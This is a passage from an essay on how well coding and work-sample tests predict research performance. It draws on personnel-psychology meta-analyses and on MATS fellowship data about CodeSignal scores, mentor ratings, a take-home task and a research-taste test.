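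An employer can at least check whether its interviewers agree by recording 20 or 30 sessions, with candidates' permission, and having a second interviewer score each recording. Their agreement will overstate the interview's reliability, because both interviewers will have seen the candidate on the same day with the same problem.

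## What personnel research says about job-specific and general tests

For more than a century, personnel psychologists have compared people's test scores with their performance at work, mostly in occupations very different from machine learning. They call a test a "sample" if candidates do part of the job, and a "sign" if it measures a trait the job seems to need, such as reasoning ability. A take-home task in which candidates evaluate a language model is a sample, an IQ test is a sign, and a general coding screen is somewhere between the two.

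### The argument for samples

People who do a task well will probably do a similar task well. When Gil noticed that the storage function was returning old replies, he showed in one afternoon that he could read unfamiliar code, knew what a plausible result looked like and bothered to check. An employer who tested these abilities separately would have to guess how much weight to give each, and might never learn whether he used them together.

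The argument for job-specific tests holds only if the test resembles the important parts of the job, and asking candidates to write attention from memory doesn't resemble them well.

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) note in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* that work samples and job-knowledge tests don't suit jobs in which people learn the skills after they start. For newcomers, a test of general ability may be more useful, because general ability has long been a very strong predictor of success in training.

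What people can do also differs from what they usually do. In US Army research in the 1980s, an observer with a checklist watched soldiers do set tasks, such as fixing a broken radio, and most soldiers presumably tried hard. Sackett and colleagues call this maximum performance, as opposed to typical performance over a long period. An engineer may read transcripts carefully during a two-hour test but stop bothering in the third week of a dull project. A short test has this problem even if it is realistic.

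### The 1998 estimates and their revision

*The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) was for many years the standard summary of the evidence, covering 19 selection procedures and 85 years of research. It found that work samples predicted job performance slightly better than tests of general cognitive ability, which measure reasoning with words, numbers and shapes. Since an employer can give an ability test to anyone, these findings made a good case for starting with one and adding other tests.

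Sackett, Zhang and colleagues then argued in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022) that psychologists had been overcorrecting their results for decades, and lowered most of the validity estimates. The last column below shows the range of validity across settings, leaving out the lowest and highest tenth.

| Test | 1998 validity | 2022 validity | Middle 80% of settings |
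|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 to 0.66 |
| Job-knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 to 0.57 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 to 0.45 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 to 0.49 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 to 0.39 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 to 0.21 |

In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same questions and interviewers score the answers by the same standard. On average, structured interviews have more than twice the validity of unstructured ones. But a badly designed structured interview can easily have lower validity than an average work sample.

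In the revised figures, the average validity of work-sample tests is only 0.02 higher than that of ability tests. The gap may be larger. Sackett and colleagues cite a later analysis by Griebe and others of 113 ability studies from this century, which found an average validity of 0.23. That would make the lead 0.10, but the averages come from different people in different jobs, so even this larger gap is not based on a direct comparison of the two kinds of test.

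Research on job-knowledge tests offers a somewhat better comparison, because the tests were at least similar in kind, although the workplaces again differed. Dye and colleagues found 164 studies, some of which used tests with little connection to the job, such as a mechanical aptitude test for stenographers. The average uncorrected correlation with performance was 0.22, but it was 0.31 in the 59 studies with a job-specific test, so relevance seems to have helped.

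In *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria*, Salgado and Moscoso (2019) analysed 630 samples and found that general ability consistently predicted work-sample scores, production records and supervisors' ratings. Schmidt and Hunter put the correlation between ability and work-sample scores at 0.38. Given that correlation and the revised validities, averaging scores from an ability test and a work sample would give a validity of about 0.39, compared with 0.33 for the work sample alone, so an employer with time for both would gain by using both.

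### Unreliable performance ratings

Most of these studies measure performance by asking a supervisor for a rating, and supervisors often disagree. If two supervisors rate the same employees, the correlation between their ratings is the reliability of a single rating. Random disagreement lowers the correlation that researchers see:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\times\sqrt{\text{reliability}}$$

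To correct for unreliable performance ratings, researchers divide the observed correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability. Sackett and colleagues mostly used a reliability of 0.60. They also cite an analysis that found 0.60 for simple jobs but 0.48 for complex ones, and research engineering is surely complex. If reliability is 0.48, a test that correlates at 0.40 with how well engineers really work will correlate at about 0.28 with their ratings, and a perfect test would correlate at only 0.69.

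The correction raised the average observed correlation for work-sample tests from 0.26 to 0.33. Correlations with ratings were divided by √0.60, and correlations with objective measures, such as output, by √0.80.

A minority of psychologists oppose this correction. Raters may disagree and both be accurate, because a research lead sees the finished results while a colleague sees the state of the code. Agreement also doesn't prove that ratings are fair. If every supervisor overrates people who speak confidently, the ratings will look reliable, and interviews that reward confident speech will seem to predict performance better than they do. This could explain part of the high figure for interviews, but not the figure for job-knowledge tests.

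### Range restriction

Range restriction also lowers the correlations that employers see, since they normally have performance data only for the people they hired. Let r be the correlation among those hired and u the standard deviation of their test scores divided by that of all applicants. If the employer selected on this test alone, an estimate of the correlation among all applicants is

$$R=\frac{r/u}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2/u^2}}$$

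Suppose a test has a validity of 0.40 and normally distributed scores, and an employer hires the top 13% of applicants. The standard deviation of scores among those hired is 0.43 times that of all applicants' scores, so u is 0.43. The correlation between scores and performance among those hired falls to 0.184. The formula converts this back to 0.40. It assumes that performance rises in a straight line with test scores and varies by the same amount at every score.

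Sackett and colleagues object to how earlier reviewers applied the formula, not to the formula itself. Those reviewers took large corrections from studies of applicants and used them for all the studies. In about 80% of the studies, however, researchers gave the test to existing employees, whom employers had hired in some other way. Hiring by interview narrows the spread of ability scores only to the extent that interview performance correlates with ability. If that correlation is 0.50 or less and the employer hires more than a tenth of applicants, the standard deviation of ability scores stays at least 90% of its original value.

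The 1998 figure for cognitive ability started from an observed correlation of 0.28. Correcting for unreliable ratings raised it to 0.36, and correcting for range restriction raised it to 0.51. The second correction assumed that applicants' scores had 1.5 times the spread of employees' scores. According to Sackett and colleagues, that would be possible only if the employers' earlier selection methods had correlated at 0.80 or more with the cognitive test, which the employers had not used. Sackett and colleagues removed that correction, included more studies and got 0.31.

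The estimate for work samples fell for a different reason. Schmidt and Hunter had relied on a 1974 review, which Sackett and colleagues replaced with a newer analysis of 54 studies. All but one of those studies tested existing employees, so neither its analysts nor Sackett and colleagues corrected for range restriction.

### Replies to the revision

In their reply, Oh, Le and Roth argue that range restriction can matter even when the people tested are existing employees. Sackett and colleagues agree, but only for cases where the earlier selection method correlated above 0.70 with the new test and the employer hired a tenth of applicants or fewer. They consider such cases too rare to affect the averages much.

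Correlations can fall a lot even when scores hardly narrow, so that answer is less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose an earlier selection process correlates at 0.50 with both a new test and later performance, and the employer hires the top fifth of applicants on that process. The standard deviation of scores on the new test falls by only 10%. But if the test correlates at 0.40 with performance among all applicants, it correlates at about 0.25 among those hired, because the process has already removed many people who would have done badly on both. The formula above would raise this only to 0.28.

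Sackett and colleagues say they prefer no correction to a doubtful one, so their figures are probably best read as cautious estimates. The error may also differ between tests. If employers had mostly hired for ability, uncorrected studies would understate ability tests more than job-specific ones, and the small gap between 0.33 and 0.31 could reverse.

Another reply, *Revisiting predictor criterion construct congruence* (2023), stresses the difference between testing methods and the qualities they measure. A structured interview is a method that can test reasoning, knowledge or tact, whereas cognitive ability is a quality. Ranking one above the other is a little like asking whether written exams are better than arithmetic. "Machine-learning exercise" also names a method. One exercise might test memory for PyTorch commands and another the habit of checking a surprising number, so there is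 no reason to expect the same validity from both.

### Tests of programming skill

Employers have tested programmers for about as long as the occupation has existed, but they have published little about whether the tests work. In the 1960s, IBM devised an aptitude test made up of number series, shape series and arithmetic word problems. *Using Students as Experimental Subjects in Software Engineering Research* (2015) describes the test as closer to a standard IQ test than to programming, and notes that people debated whether it predicted performance.

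Duvall (1981), in *Predictive Validation of a Computer Programmer Selection Test*, compared scores on another aptitude test with supervisors' ratings of 32 programmers at a tax-processing company. The scores did not predict the ratings, but the sample was very small. If the true correlation had been 0.25, a study of this size would have had only a 28% chance of finding a statistically significant result. The programmers had also already been hired, so range restriction may have hidden part of any relationship.

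A much more careful test came from Bergersen, Sjøberg and Dybå in 2014. Over two days, 65 professional developers from eight countries solved 19 Java tasks. The researchers used a Rasch model, which places people and tasks on one scale. In its simplest form, the chance that someone with skill s solves a task of difficulty d is

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s-d)}}$$

In the model, someone whose skill equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time, and someone one unit above it succeeds 73% of the time. A task that many weak developers solve but strong ones fail doesn't fit the model and may not measure the same skill as the other tasks. An employer could check its own coding problems this way.

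Bergersen and colleagues found that their tasks measured skill consistently and that scores related to other variables as theory predicted. One of these variables was experience, and *Do you really code?* (2021) reports that its correlation with skill was largest in the first year and disappeared after about four years. This fits the wider research, in which years of experience have very low validity, and suggests that an employer can learn something from a skill test that a senior engineer's CV does not show.

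A test that measures programming skill well may not predict job performance well, and it is even less certain to predict research performance. There is even less evidence for the newer formats. In *Towards Evidence-Based Tech Hiring Pipelines*, Brown and Vaishampayan (2025) propose more realistic settings for technical interviews but acknowledge that there is little empirical research on whether alternatives such as take-home tasks work. Romaniuk similarly finds few studies of how software employers have applied personnel research.

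### Selecting on two scores at once

An employer that tries to fill this gap with its own records has usually hired people based on several tests together, in which case the correction for a single test fails badly.

Suppose an organisation scores applicants on a coding test and a research task, then admits the 13% with the highest totals. The two scores are independent, and each correlates at 0.40 with later performance. If each score is measured in standard deviations from the applicant average, the pass mark for the total is about 1.6.

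Ines scores 1.6 in coding and 0 in research, and Jun scores the reverse. Both just get in, and the tests predict the same performance for them, 0.4 × 1.6 = 0.64 standard deviations above the average applicant. Anyone who later compares only their coding scores will see a large difference that doesn't predict any difference in performance.

This happens throughout the admitted group. The two scores were unrelated among applicants, but among those admitted they correlate at about −0.69, because people with a low score on one test needed a high score on the other. The covariance of coding scores with performance falls from 0.40 to 0.074. The standard deviation of coding scores falls from 1 to 0.77 and that of performance from 1 to 0.86, so the correlation is

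$$r=\frac{0.074}{0.77\times0.86}\approx0.11$$

By symmetry, the research task's correlation also falls to 0.11. An analyst who corrected for range restriction by putting r = 0.11 and u = 0.77 into the formula would get only 0.14, far below the true 0.40. The formula assumes that the organisation selected on coding scores alone, so it doesn't account for the stronger research scores of people hired with weak coding scores.

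The analyst can get the right answer by applying the formula to the sum of the two scores, which is what the organisation used for selection. Among those admitted, the sum correlates at 0.28 with performance and u is 0.43, so the formula gives 0.57. To separate the two tests, the analyst can fit a model that predicts performance from both scores together. Each score then gets its original weight of 0.40, apart from sampling error.

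Both solutions require complete records. If staff also admitted people because of an impressive reference or a good conversation and wrote nothing down, the analyst can't fully correct for the selection. This is a reason to be cautious about correlations among admitted MATS fellows.

### Peter Norvig and programming contests

The best-known claim about coding tests and job performance has the same problem. *Berksons paradox* (2015) quotes Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, as saying in a recorded talk that winning programming contests was "actually a negative factor for performing well on the job". Norvig suggested that winners were used to solving problems quickly and moving on. Many people took this as proof that algorithm puzzles select bad engineers.

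*Norvig's claim that programming competitions correlate negatively with being good* (2015) used simulations to support a different explanation. If Google gave contest skill too much weight in hiring, that skill can correlate negatively with performance among its employees even if the correlation is positive among programmers in general. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox. If an employer in the two-test example used contest success instead of the coding test, counted it twice as heavily as the other score and hired only the top 1%, the correlation between contest success and performance among those hired would be about −0.07. With equal weights, it would be 0.06.

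The mistake would have lowered validity among Google's applicants only slightly, from 0.57 with the equal sum to 0.54 with the unequal one. So a negative correlation among employees doesn't show that contests are a bad sign, or even that the hiring process was poor.

In a 2009 book of interviews with programmers, Norvig said that getting the worst possible score in one interview was among the best indicators of success at Google. *Interviewing* (2010) reproduces the passage. Presumably Google hired such candidates only when something else about them was outstanding, so the pattern is not a reason to look for people who fail interviews.

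Furrow (2017), a former engineering lead for Google's Code Jam contest, describes further problems with the contest study in *No, programming competitions don't produce bad engineers*. Furrow says the finding came from a statistical model, built in the mid-2000s, that put the winner of a major contest in the same category as someone who had done badly in a regional one. The model also contained many related features, so the weight on any one of them was hard to interpret. Furrow recalls, warning that this is partly hearsay, that senior engineers attacked the study and Google soon ended the project.

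Norvig later withdrew the claim. He explained that the correlation had appeared in a small initial dataset and disappeared once Google had more data. When a company examines many rare characteristics, some will seem to matter by chance. If it checks 100 irrelevant characteristics at the usual 5% significance level, it should expect about five false findings.

The reported effect therefore probably didn't exist, although Berkson's paradox would have been a sound explanation for it. The correction doesn't show that contest success is useless, because selection could produce a near-zero correlation among Google's employees even if contest success predicted performance fairly well among applicants.

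### From other occupations to research engineering

Sackett and colleagues see no clear reason why a job-specific knowledge test should predict performance better for accountants than for engineers, so the general case for relevant tests probably applies to research engineers too. The exact figures are a much weaker guide, because they describe overall job performance, often in jobs where output is easier to judge than the trustworthiness of an experiment.

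Applicants for AI safety jobs also have more reason to practise than the people tested in 53 of the 54 work-sample studies, who already held the job they were tested for. Sackett and colleagues note that people can improve at work samples and knowledge tests through study. If some applicants have rehearsed an exercise and others haven't, its validity could fall well below 0.33.

The published averages also combine well-designed tests with poor ones, so an employer's own test may predict better or worse than the average. A job-specific test is easiest to justify when the applicant is experienced and staff have tried out the task and score it consistently. The case is considerably weaker for a newcomer whom the organisation intends to train, and a general test could predict that person's performance better.

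A single safety organisation would struggle to show from its own data whether a job-specific test predicts performance better than a general one. Suppose scores on a machine-learning exercise correlate at 0.30 with ratings of later experiments, scores on a general coding test correlate at 0.20 with the same ratings, and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.40 with each other. An employer would need scores and ratings for about 860 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. Several employers would have to use the same two tests, rate experimental work in the same way and combine their records.

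## What MATS data show about coding scores and research performance

No AI safety employer appears to have published applicants' coding scores alongside ratings of their later research. The closest data come from MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security), a research fellowship that pairs fellows with mentors from AI companies and research groups. MATS accepts about 4–7% of its applicants.

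According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, fellows receive a grant of $1,600 a week for 12 weeks, work on their own research project, and meet their mentor for at least an hour a week. A mentor who rates a fellow at the end may therefore have spent little more than 12 hours in meetings with them. An employee's supervisor usually has much longer to form a view.

### Where the figures come from

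The figures are on an unsigned website, dated 10 May 2026, with 31 short analyses of applicants and fellows. MATS (2026) almost certainly produced it, because outsiders wouldn't have access to mentors' private ratings or the scores of rejected applicants. MATS's *C5 — Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* says that "Sanyu" re-sorted past applicants' experience, and MATS's staff page *Sanyu Rajakumar* says that he runs the application process. The methods notes in MATS's *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* refer to a "CLAUDE.md" file and "project memory", so a Claude coding agent probably did much of the work.

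MATS's current application guides don't mention the analysis, which is best read as an internal working document. Its text sometimes contradicts its tables. For example, according to the text, application data explain less than 25% of the variation in mentors' ratings, but the table gives 34% for one cohort and 26% for another.

### Admission and mentor ratings

The test in MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* is CodeSignal's Industry Coding Assessment, in which candidates repeatedly extend one small program. Cohorts 7.0, 8.0 and 9.0 all used it. Applicants have sometimes used the same test result for both an employer and a fellowship. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes sending MATS a CodeSignal score from a recent Anthropic application.

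MATS uses the AUC to measure how well scores predicted admission. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen successful applicant outscored a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. To measure how scores relate to performance, MATS correlates fellows' ranks on the coding test with their ranks on the average mentor rating. The intervals for the correlations below are approximate and treat fellows as independent.

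| | Cohort 7.0 | Cohort 8.0 | Cohort 9.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a score | 499 | 894 | 924 |
| Of these, admitted or offered a place | 60 | 72 | 117 |
| AUC for admission | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Fellows with a score and a rating | 57 | 70 | 71 |
| Correlation with mentor rating | −0.11 | −0.18 | 0.02 |
| 95% interval | −0.36 to 0.16 | −0.40 to 0.05 | −0.21 to 0.25 |

Applicants with high CodeSignal scores were considerably more likely to get into MATS, but their mentors didn't rate them more highly than other participants. MATS calls this the "CodeSignal paradox".

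Each cohort is too small to show much alone. Detecting a correlation of 0.2 with 80% power takes about 194 people, and cohort 9.0 had only a 39% chance of detecting one. Together, however, the three cohorts have 198 fellows. The usual way to combine correlations is to convert each to a value z, which is almost the same number when the correlation is small, and weight it by the number of fellows minus three:

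$$\bar z=\frac{54(-0.106)+67(-0.186)+68(0.022)}{189}\approx-0.088$$

The standard error is 1/√189, or about 0.073. Converted back to a correlation, the pooled estimate is about −0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.23 to 0.05. So even a weak positive correlation of 0.1 between coding scores and mentors' ratings looks unlikely among fellows.

The average rating covers more than research skill. Mentors score domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and mission alignment, the last of which has little to do with programming. Pooling each of the four in the same way, and assuming the same numbers of fellows, gives:

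| Rating | 7.0 | 8.0 | 9.0 | Pooled | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain skill | −0.06 | −0.12 | 0.08 | −0.03 | −0.17 to 0.11 |
| Research execution | −0.09 | −0.08 | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.21 to 0.07 |
| AI safety knowledge | −0.18 | −0.33 | 0.05 | −0.15 | −0.29 to −0.01 |
| Mission alignment | −0.29 | −0.33 | −0.14 | −0.25 | −0.38 to −0.11 |

Research execution is the closest of the four to experimental productivity, and coding scores did not predict it either.

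MATS describes these correlations as small and inconsistent, but the correlation between coding scores and mission alignment is negative in every cohort. Berkson's paradox is a likelier explanation than strong programmers caring less about AI safety, because applicants with modest coding scores needed another strength to get in, such as obvious commitment to the field.

### How much validity selection could hide

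Coding scores predicted admission partly because reviewers could use them to choose fellows in the second stage of selection in all three cohorts. Even randomly assigned scores would have predicted admission if reviewers had taken them seriously.

Selection can also make the test look less predictive among fellows than it would be among all applicants. The usual correction for range restriction doesn't work here because MATS didn't select on coding scores alone.

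A rough alternative is to treat admission as one overall judgement, with MATS taking the applicants it judged best. In the following formula, v is the correlation between coding scores and ratings that MATS would have seen if it had admitted everyone, and r is the correlation it saw among fellows:

$$v=r\sqrt{(1-a^2k)(1-b^2k)}+abk$$

Here a is the correlation between coding scores and the overall judgement, b is the unknown correlation between the judgement and later ratings, and k is the share of the variance in the judgement that selection removes. Across the three cohorts, 11% of applicants with scores were admitted or offered a place, so k is about 0.82. If scores are normally distributed, the AUCs imply that a was between about 0.36 and 0.54, and the table uses 0.45.

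| Correlation of admission judgement with ratings (b) | v from the pooled estimate of −0.09 | v from the upper end, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.08 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.23 |

The coding test may have had some validity if MATS was good at choosing fellows, but if MATS was bad at it (b = 0), selection barely reduced the test's measured validity and the test was useless. Using research execution instead of the average rating raises the validity estimates by only about 0.02.

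Mentors' ratings are also noisy. Nobody has published their reliability, but if it were 0.48, the figure Sackett and colleagues cite for complex jobs, the correlations with real performance would be about 1.4 times as large. The highest figure in the table would rise from 0.23 to 0.33, the same as the average for work samples. But this requires generous assumptions, including a b of 0.5, which would mean that MATS's judgement correlates at 0.72 with real performance, far higher than any single method in the personnel research. If b were 0.3, that correlation would be a more believable 0.43, and the coding test's correlation would be at most about 0.23.

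These facts are therefore consistent with a modestly useful test, with a validity of perhaps 0.1 or 0.2, but hard to reconcile with a very good one. Even if MATS's admission judgement predicted ratings perfectly, the upper end of the range for v would be slightly below 0.4.

#### Cheaters and missing scores

MATS gave applicants who cheated on the coding test a score of zero, which probably raised the AUCs a little. If 6% of the unsuccessful applicants were cheaters and no cheater got in, removing the cheaters would lower an AUC of 0.70 to about 0.68.

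The zeros could matter more for the ratings. If three of the 70 fellows in cohort 8.0 had cheated but were the three best researchers, moving them from the middle of the coding ranking to the bottom would lower the correlation by about 0.12. MATS doesn't report how many fellows had a zero. It would have been better to leave those fellows out of the calculation.

Another 77 of the 275 fellows with ratings had no coding score, perhaps because their research stream (a team led by one or more mentors) hadn't asked for one. If some fellows with scores had projects that involved little programming, that would also weaken the correlation.

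#### What other information predicted

Some parts of the application apparently predicted mentors' ratings, which suggests that selection had not hidden every relationship. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports how much of the variance in ratings the application data jointly explained. The data included coding scores, education, experience and, in 8.0 and 9.0, reviewers' scores.

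| Cohort | Fellows | Variance explained | Expected from useless predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 57 | 8% | 9% |
| 8.0 | 67 | 34% | 14% |
| 9.0 | 55 | 26% | 17% |

The last column assumes five predictors in 7.0 and nine in the other cohorts, as MATS's description suggests. A model with many predictors and few people will always fit some of the noise. After adjustment for this, the application data explained none of the variance in 7.0, about 23% in 8.0 and about 12% in 9.0. A summary page, MATS's *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*, gives smaller samples for 7.0 and 8.0. If those sample sizes are correct, even the adjusted figures for these two cohorts are too high.

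MATS separately tested four scores given by reviewers, for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation. Together they explained 16% of the variance among 86 fellows in cohort 8.0 and 18% among 59 in 9.0. After the same adjustment, both figures fall to about 12%, a correlation of roughly 0.35. Selection would have weakened this relationship as well, so it is less likely to be the only reason the coding test failed. The comparison favors the reviewers, though, because they gave four scores and one of them measured motivation, which mentors also rate.

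### What mentors' ratings measure

These results don't help much if the mentor ratings measure research performance poorly. In MATS's *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, one overall factor explains 60–69% of the variance in the four ratings, depending on the cohort. It would explain about 25% if the ratings were unrelated. The average correlation between two ratings is roughly 0.5 to 0.6.

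MATS attributes this to a halo effect, in which a mentor who likes one aspect of a fellow's work rates the fellow highly on all of them. Some of the overlap may be real, since someone who knows a field well will usually run better experiments in it. But an engineer who builds experiments quickly and explains them badly might get a mediocre score for research execution only because the mentor found meetings frustrating.

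MATS goes too far when it concludes that predicting one rating is essentially the same as predicting any other. A second factor explains another 21–23% of the variance, and coding scores are clearly negatively correlated with mission alignment but almost uncorrelated with domain skill. Future analyses should keep the ratings separate.

The ratings are also bunched together. MATS's *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* gives an average of 7.2 out of 10 for cohort 8.0, with half of all fellows between 6.6 and 7.8. If one mentor gives 8 for work that another would give 7, that difference alone could move a fellow across most of that range. MATS places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort, so many mentors rate only one or two people, which makes it very hard to tell whether a high rating reflects an excellent fellow or a generous mentor. After interviewing 23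 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, MATS recommended standardised mentor evaluations.

Mentors' ratings correlate only weakly with other measures of fellows' work. In MATS's *D6 — Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, reviewers' scores for fellows' research plans correlate with mentors' ratings at only 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in the three cohorts. The reviewers' scores also have almost no correlation with whether fellows later published. Some disagreement is expected because a plan differs from a finished project, but correlations this low suggest that at least one of the measures is very noisy.

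MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* finds that application data predicted who published, with AUCs of 0.72 to 0.78, but MATS tested each model on the same people it had used to fit it, and one model had only 21 people. Fellows from MATS 9.0 had also had only about six months to publish.

Most importantly for a coding test, mentors don't rate implementation speed, the skill Perez weights most heavily. A coding screen could predict how fast fellows write experiments and still not correlate with their average rating.

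### The advice to drop the screen

MATS recommends dropping or de-emphasising CodeSignal. The case for de-emphasising it is good, because among people who had got through the whole process, coding scores did not usefully predict their mentors' ratings. The test also takes time: the 2,317 applicants with scores would have spent about 3,500 hours on it in total if each sat it once for the full 90 minutes.

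Dropping the coding test completely is harder to justify, because few people with very low scores got into MATS and the data can't show how they would have done. The test might be useless for choosing between two good programmers but still identify applicants who would struggle to run any experiment. A low pass mark, with no extra credit for scores above it, would fit this evidence better than a ranking.

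Even a weak test can be worth giving to a large pool. If the coding test's validity were 0.2, choosing the top 11% of applicants by score alone would raise average performance by about a third of a standard deviation. But MATS already had other information about applicants, so the test would be worth using only if it improved on predictions made from that information.

In cohort 10.0, MATS's custom CodeSignal test added very little information about whom the mentors would choose beyond the overall score that language models produced by grading applicants' materials. MATS's *A2 — Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* reports that CodeSignal had an AUC of 0.61 for predicting whether at least one stream would rank an applicant among the people it wanted. Adding CodeSignal to the overall score raised that score's AUC by only 0.011, with an interval from −0.020 to 0.039.

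MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* is more favourable, concluding that the special route to the mentors "added clear value". MATS advanced 14 applicants this way because their CodeSignal scores were in the top 10%, although they had missed the usual bar. Streams ranked five of them, compared with none of the 14 lowest-scoring applicants who had advanced normally.

The comparison group makes this result look better than it is. Its overall score averaged 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 4, so low that some of those applicants may have had missing data. The 14 CodeSignal applicants averaged 2.55, slightly above the 2.46 average for everyone who reached that stage, and would probably have beaten the comparison group without any help from the coding test. Streams ranked 19% of everyone at that stage, which falls within the CodeSignal group's interval of 16% to 61%. Ranking an applicant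 also shows only that a mentor wanted to work with them.

MATS seems to have replaced the general test rather than given up coding tests. In *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, someone accepted for autumn 2026 describes a 90-minute "applied AI assessment" on writing evaluations of language models' answers, with an AI assistant available. The applicant scored 435 out of 600, which seemed low next to scores others reported online, but still got a place with OpenAI's safety team. MATS tells winter 2027 applicants who reach the coding assessment to expect it to take 3 to 5 hours.

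The new test sounds much closer to the work. MATS has not published any evidence that it predicts the work better.

### The Megastream take-home

In cohort 10.0, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly ran a stream called Megastream, which gave applicants a longer test, a five-hour research-engineering take-home. MATS's *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* compares the take-home scores of the 87 people who completed it with their earlier scores. This comparison of general and job-specific tests is less direct than it first appears. The engineering and maths ratings below come from language models that graded applicants' materials, not from tests.

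| Earlier measure | Correlation with take-home score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| CodeSignal score | 0.15 | −0.08 to 0.36 |
| Software engineering rating | 0.15 | −0.07 to 0.36 |
| Machine-learning engineering rating | 0.05 | −0.15 to 0.25 |
| Maths rating | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.05 |
| Overall application score | 0.05 | −0.17 to 0.26 |

The intervals are too wide to conclude that general programming skill matters more in a research task than machine-learning experience, and all of them include zero. MATS also points out that everyone who took the test had already passed several filters, so the correlations would probably be higher among all applicants.

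More importantly, the table shows only which earlier measures agree with the take-home. MATS never compared take-home scores with later performance. The take-home may predict that performance very well, or it may be too noisy to predict it at all. Its correlation of 0.15 with CodeSignal is compatible with either. These data therefore don't show that a research-engineering task predicts research performance better than a general coding screen does.

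If the two tests each had a validity of 0.3 and correlated at 0.15 with each other, their average would have a validity of about 0.40. However, nobody has tested whether the take-home is valid.

Ratings from cohort 10.0 could help, but MATS doesn't appear to have published them, and they will cover too few people to settle the question. Megastream made offers to only six people who took the test. Their average score was 32, compared with 22 for the 80 people it rejected after the test. Other streams ranked 29% of those 80, or about 23 people, so at most around 29 of the 87 could have become fellows through these routes. With 29 people, MATS would have only about a 35% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3.

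### The research-taste test

MATS also tested some applicants' research judgement. MATS's *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* describes an exercise in which applicants evaluated a hypothetical research direction. In the version that the 11.0 applicant took, they mainly had to come up with hypotheses about a fictional AI scenario and decide which follow-ups to do first. Noticing that a flattery experiment lacks a comparison with true statements is more like these tasks than like a coding test.

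In cohort 10.0, 393 applicants took the test:

| Result | Applicants | Average score | Ranked by at least one stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 64 | 47% |
| Meets expectations | 173 | 53 | 28% |
| Near expectations | 91 | 46 | 21% |
| Below expectations | 50 | 35 | 12% |
| Cheated | 24 | 64 | 12% |

The research-taste test had an AUC of 0.63 for being ranked, about the same as the overall application score among the same people. The two scores were almost uncorrelated (0.03), so the test seems to measure something that applicants' materials don't show. Adding the test to the overall score raised the AUC by 0.045, but the interval runs from −0.005 to 0.095. Adding CodeSignal raised it by 0.011, though that figure comes from a larger group that includes people who didn't take the research-taste test.

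Streams chose whether to use the research-taste test, so mentors presumably looked at the results. The test would then predict their choices partly because it influenced them, as CodeSignal did with admission in earlier cohorts. If MATS had measured nothing after admission in cohorts 7.0 to 9.0, CodeSignal would have looked excellent, with higher AUCs than the research-taste test has now. The research-taste test could also turn out to predict selection better than later performance.

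The applicants who cheated scored as well as the best honest applicants, so an employer that looked only at scores would have ranked them near the top. MATS's *D4 — Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships* reports that scores on the two parts of the test correlated at 0.64, and suggests shortening the test to one part.

Mentors' choices are not much help in judging machine-learning skills either. In MATS's *A3 — Are the composite weights right?*, the machine-learning engineering rating had a slightly negative weight in predicting whom mentors would rank, in a model that also included research skills, software engineering, maths and soft skills. Research skills had by far the largest weight. MATS notes that the negative weight may be due to overlap between the machine-learning rating and the others. The rating was also a judgement of past experience, so a debugging exercise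 might give quite different results.

### Other research programmes and a better test

Similar data from other fields are not encouraging about selection in general. Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues used machine learning to predict the careers of trainees in medical research. In national data, application information did not predict whether trainees ended up in a research-oriented workplace or how much of their time there they spent on research. In a more detailed dataset from two institutions, even publications during the PhD did not predict the type of workplace. But careers also depend on funding, family and what someone wants to do, so this result is weak evidence about whether a coding test can predict the quality of someone's experiments in the near term.

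MATS could run a much better study at fairly low cost. It could give every applicant to its empirical streams both a general coding test and a short research-engineering task, and hide the scores from everyone involved in selection until the fellowship ended. The scores then couldn't directly affect who got in, although selection on related skills would still narrow the range of scores among fellows. If every fellow took both tests, two cohorts of 120 would be enough to detect a correlation of 0.2 between either test and research performance, but not a small difference between the two correlations.

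The ratings would also need to improve. Two people who don't know the test scores could independently score the same piece of each fellow's work, such as an experiment with its code and write-up. They could record how long the experiment took, whether the result could be reproduced and whether the fellow had checked the obvious alternative explanations. Those scores would measure experimental productivity much better than a mentor's overall impression does.

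## How hiring tests changed as roles and applicants multiplied

MATS can consider a study like this because so many people now take its tests. Safety organisations used to assess engineers one at a time. In 2016 Catherine Olsson wrote to Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder she knew slightly, to ask about jobs there. OpenAI asked her to spend her afternoons and evenings building an interface to one of its tools, as she recounts in *PhD or programming?*, an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2018). The trial went well and OpenAI hired her.

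### Individual assessment, 2017 to 2021

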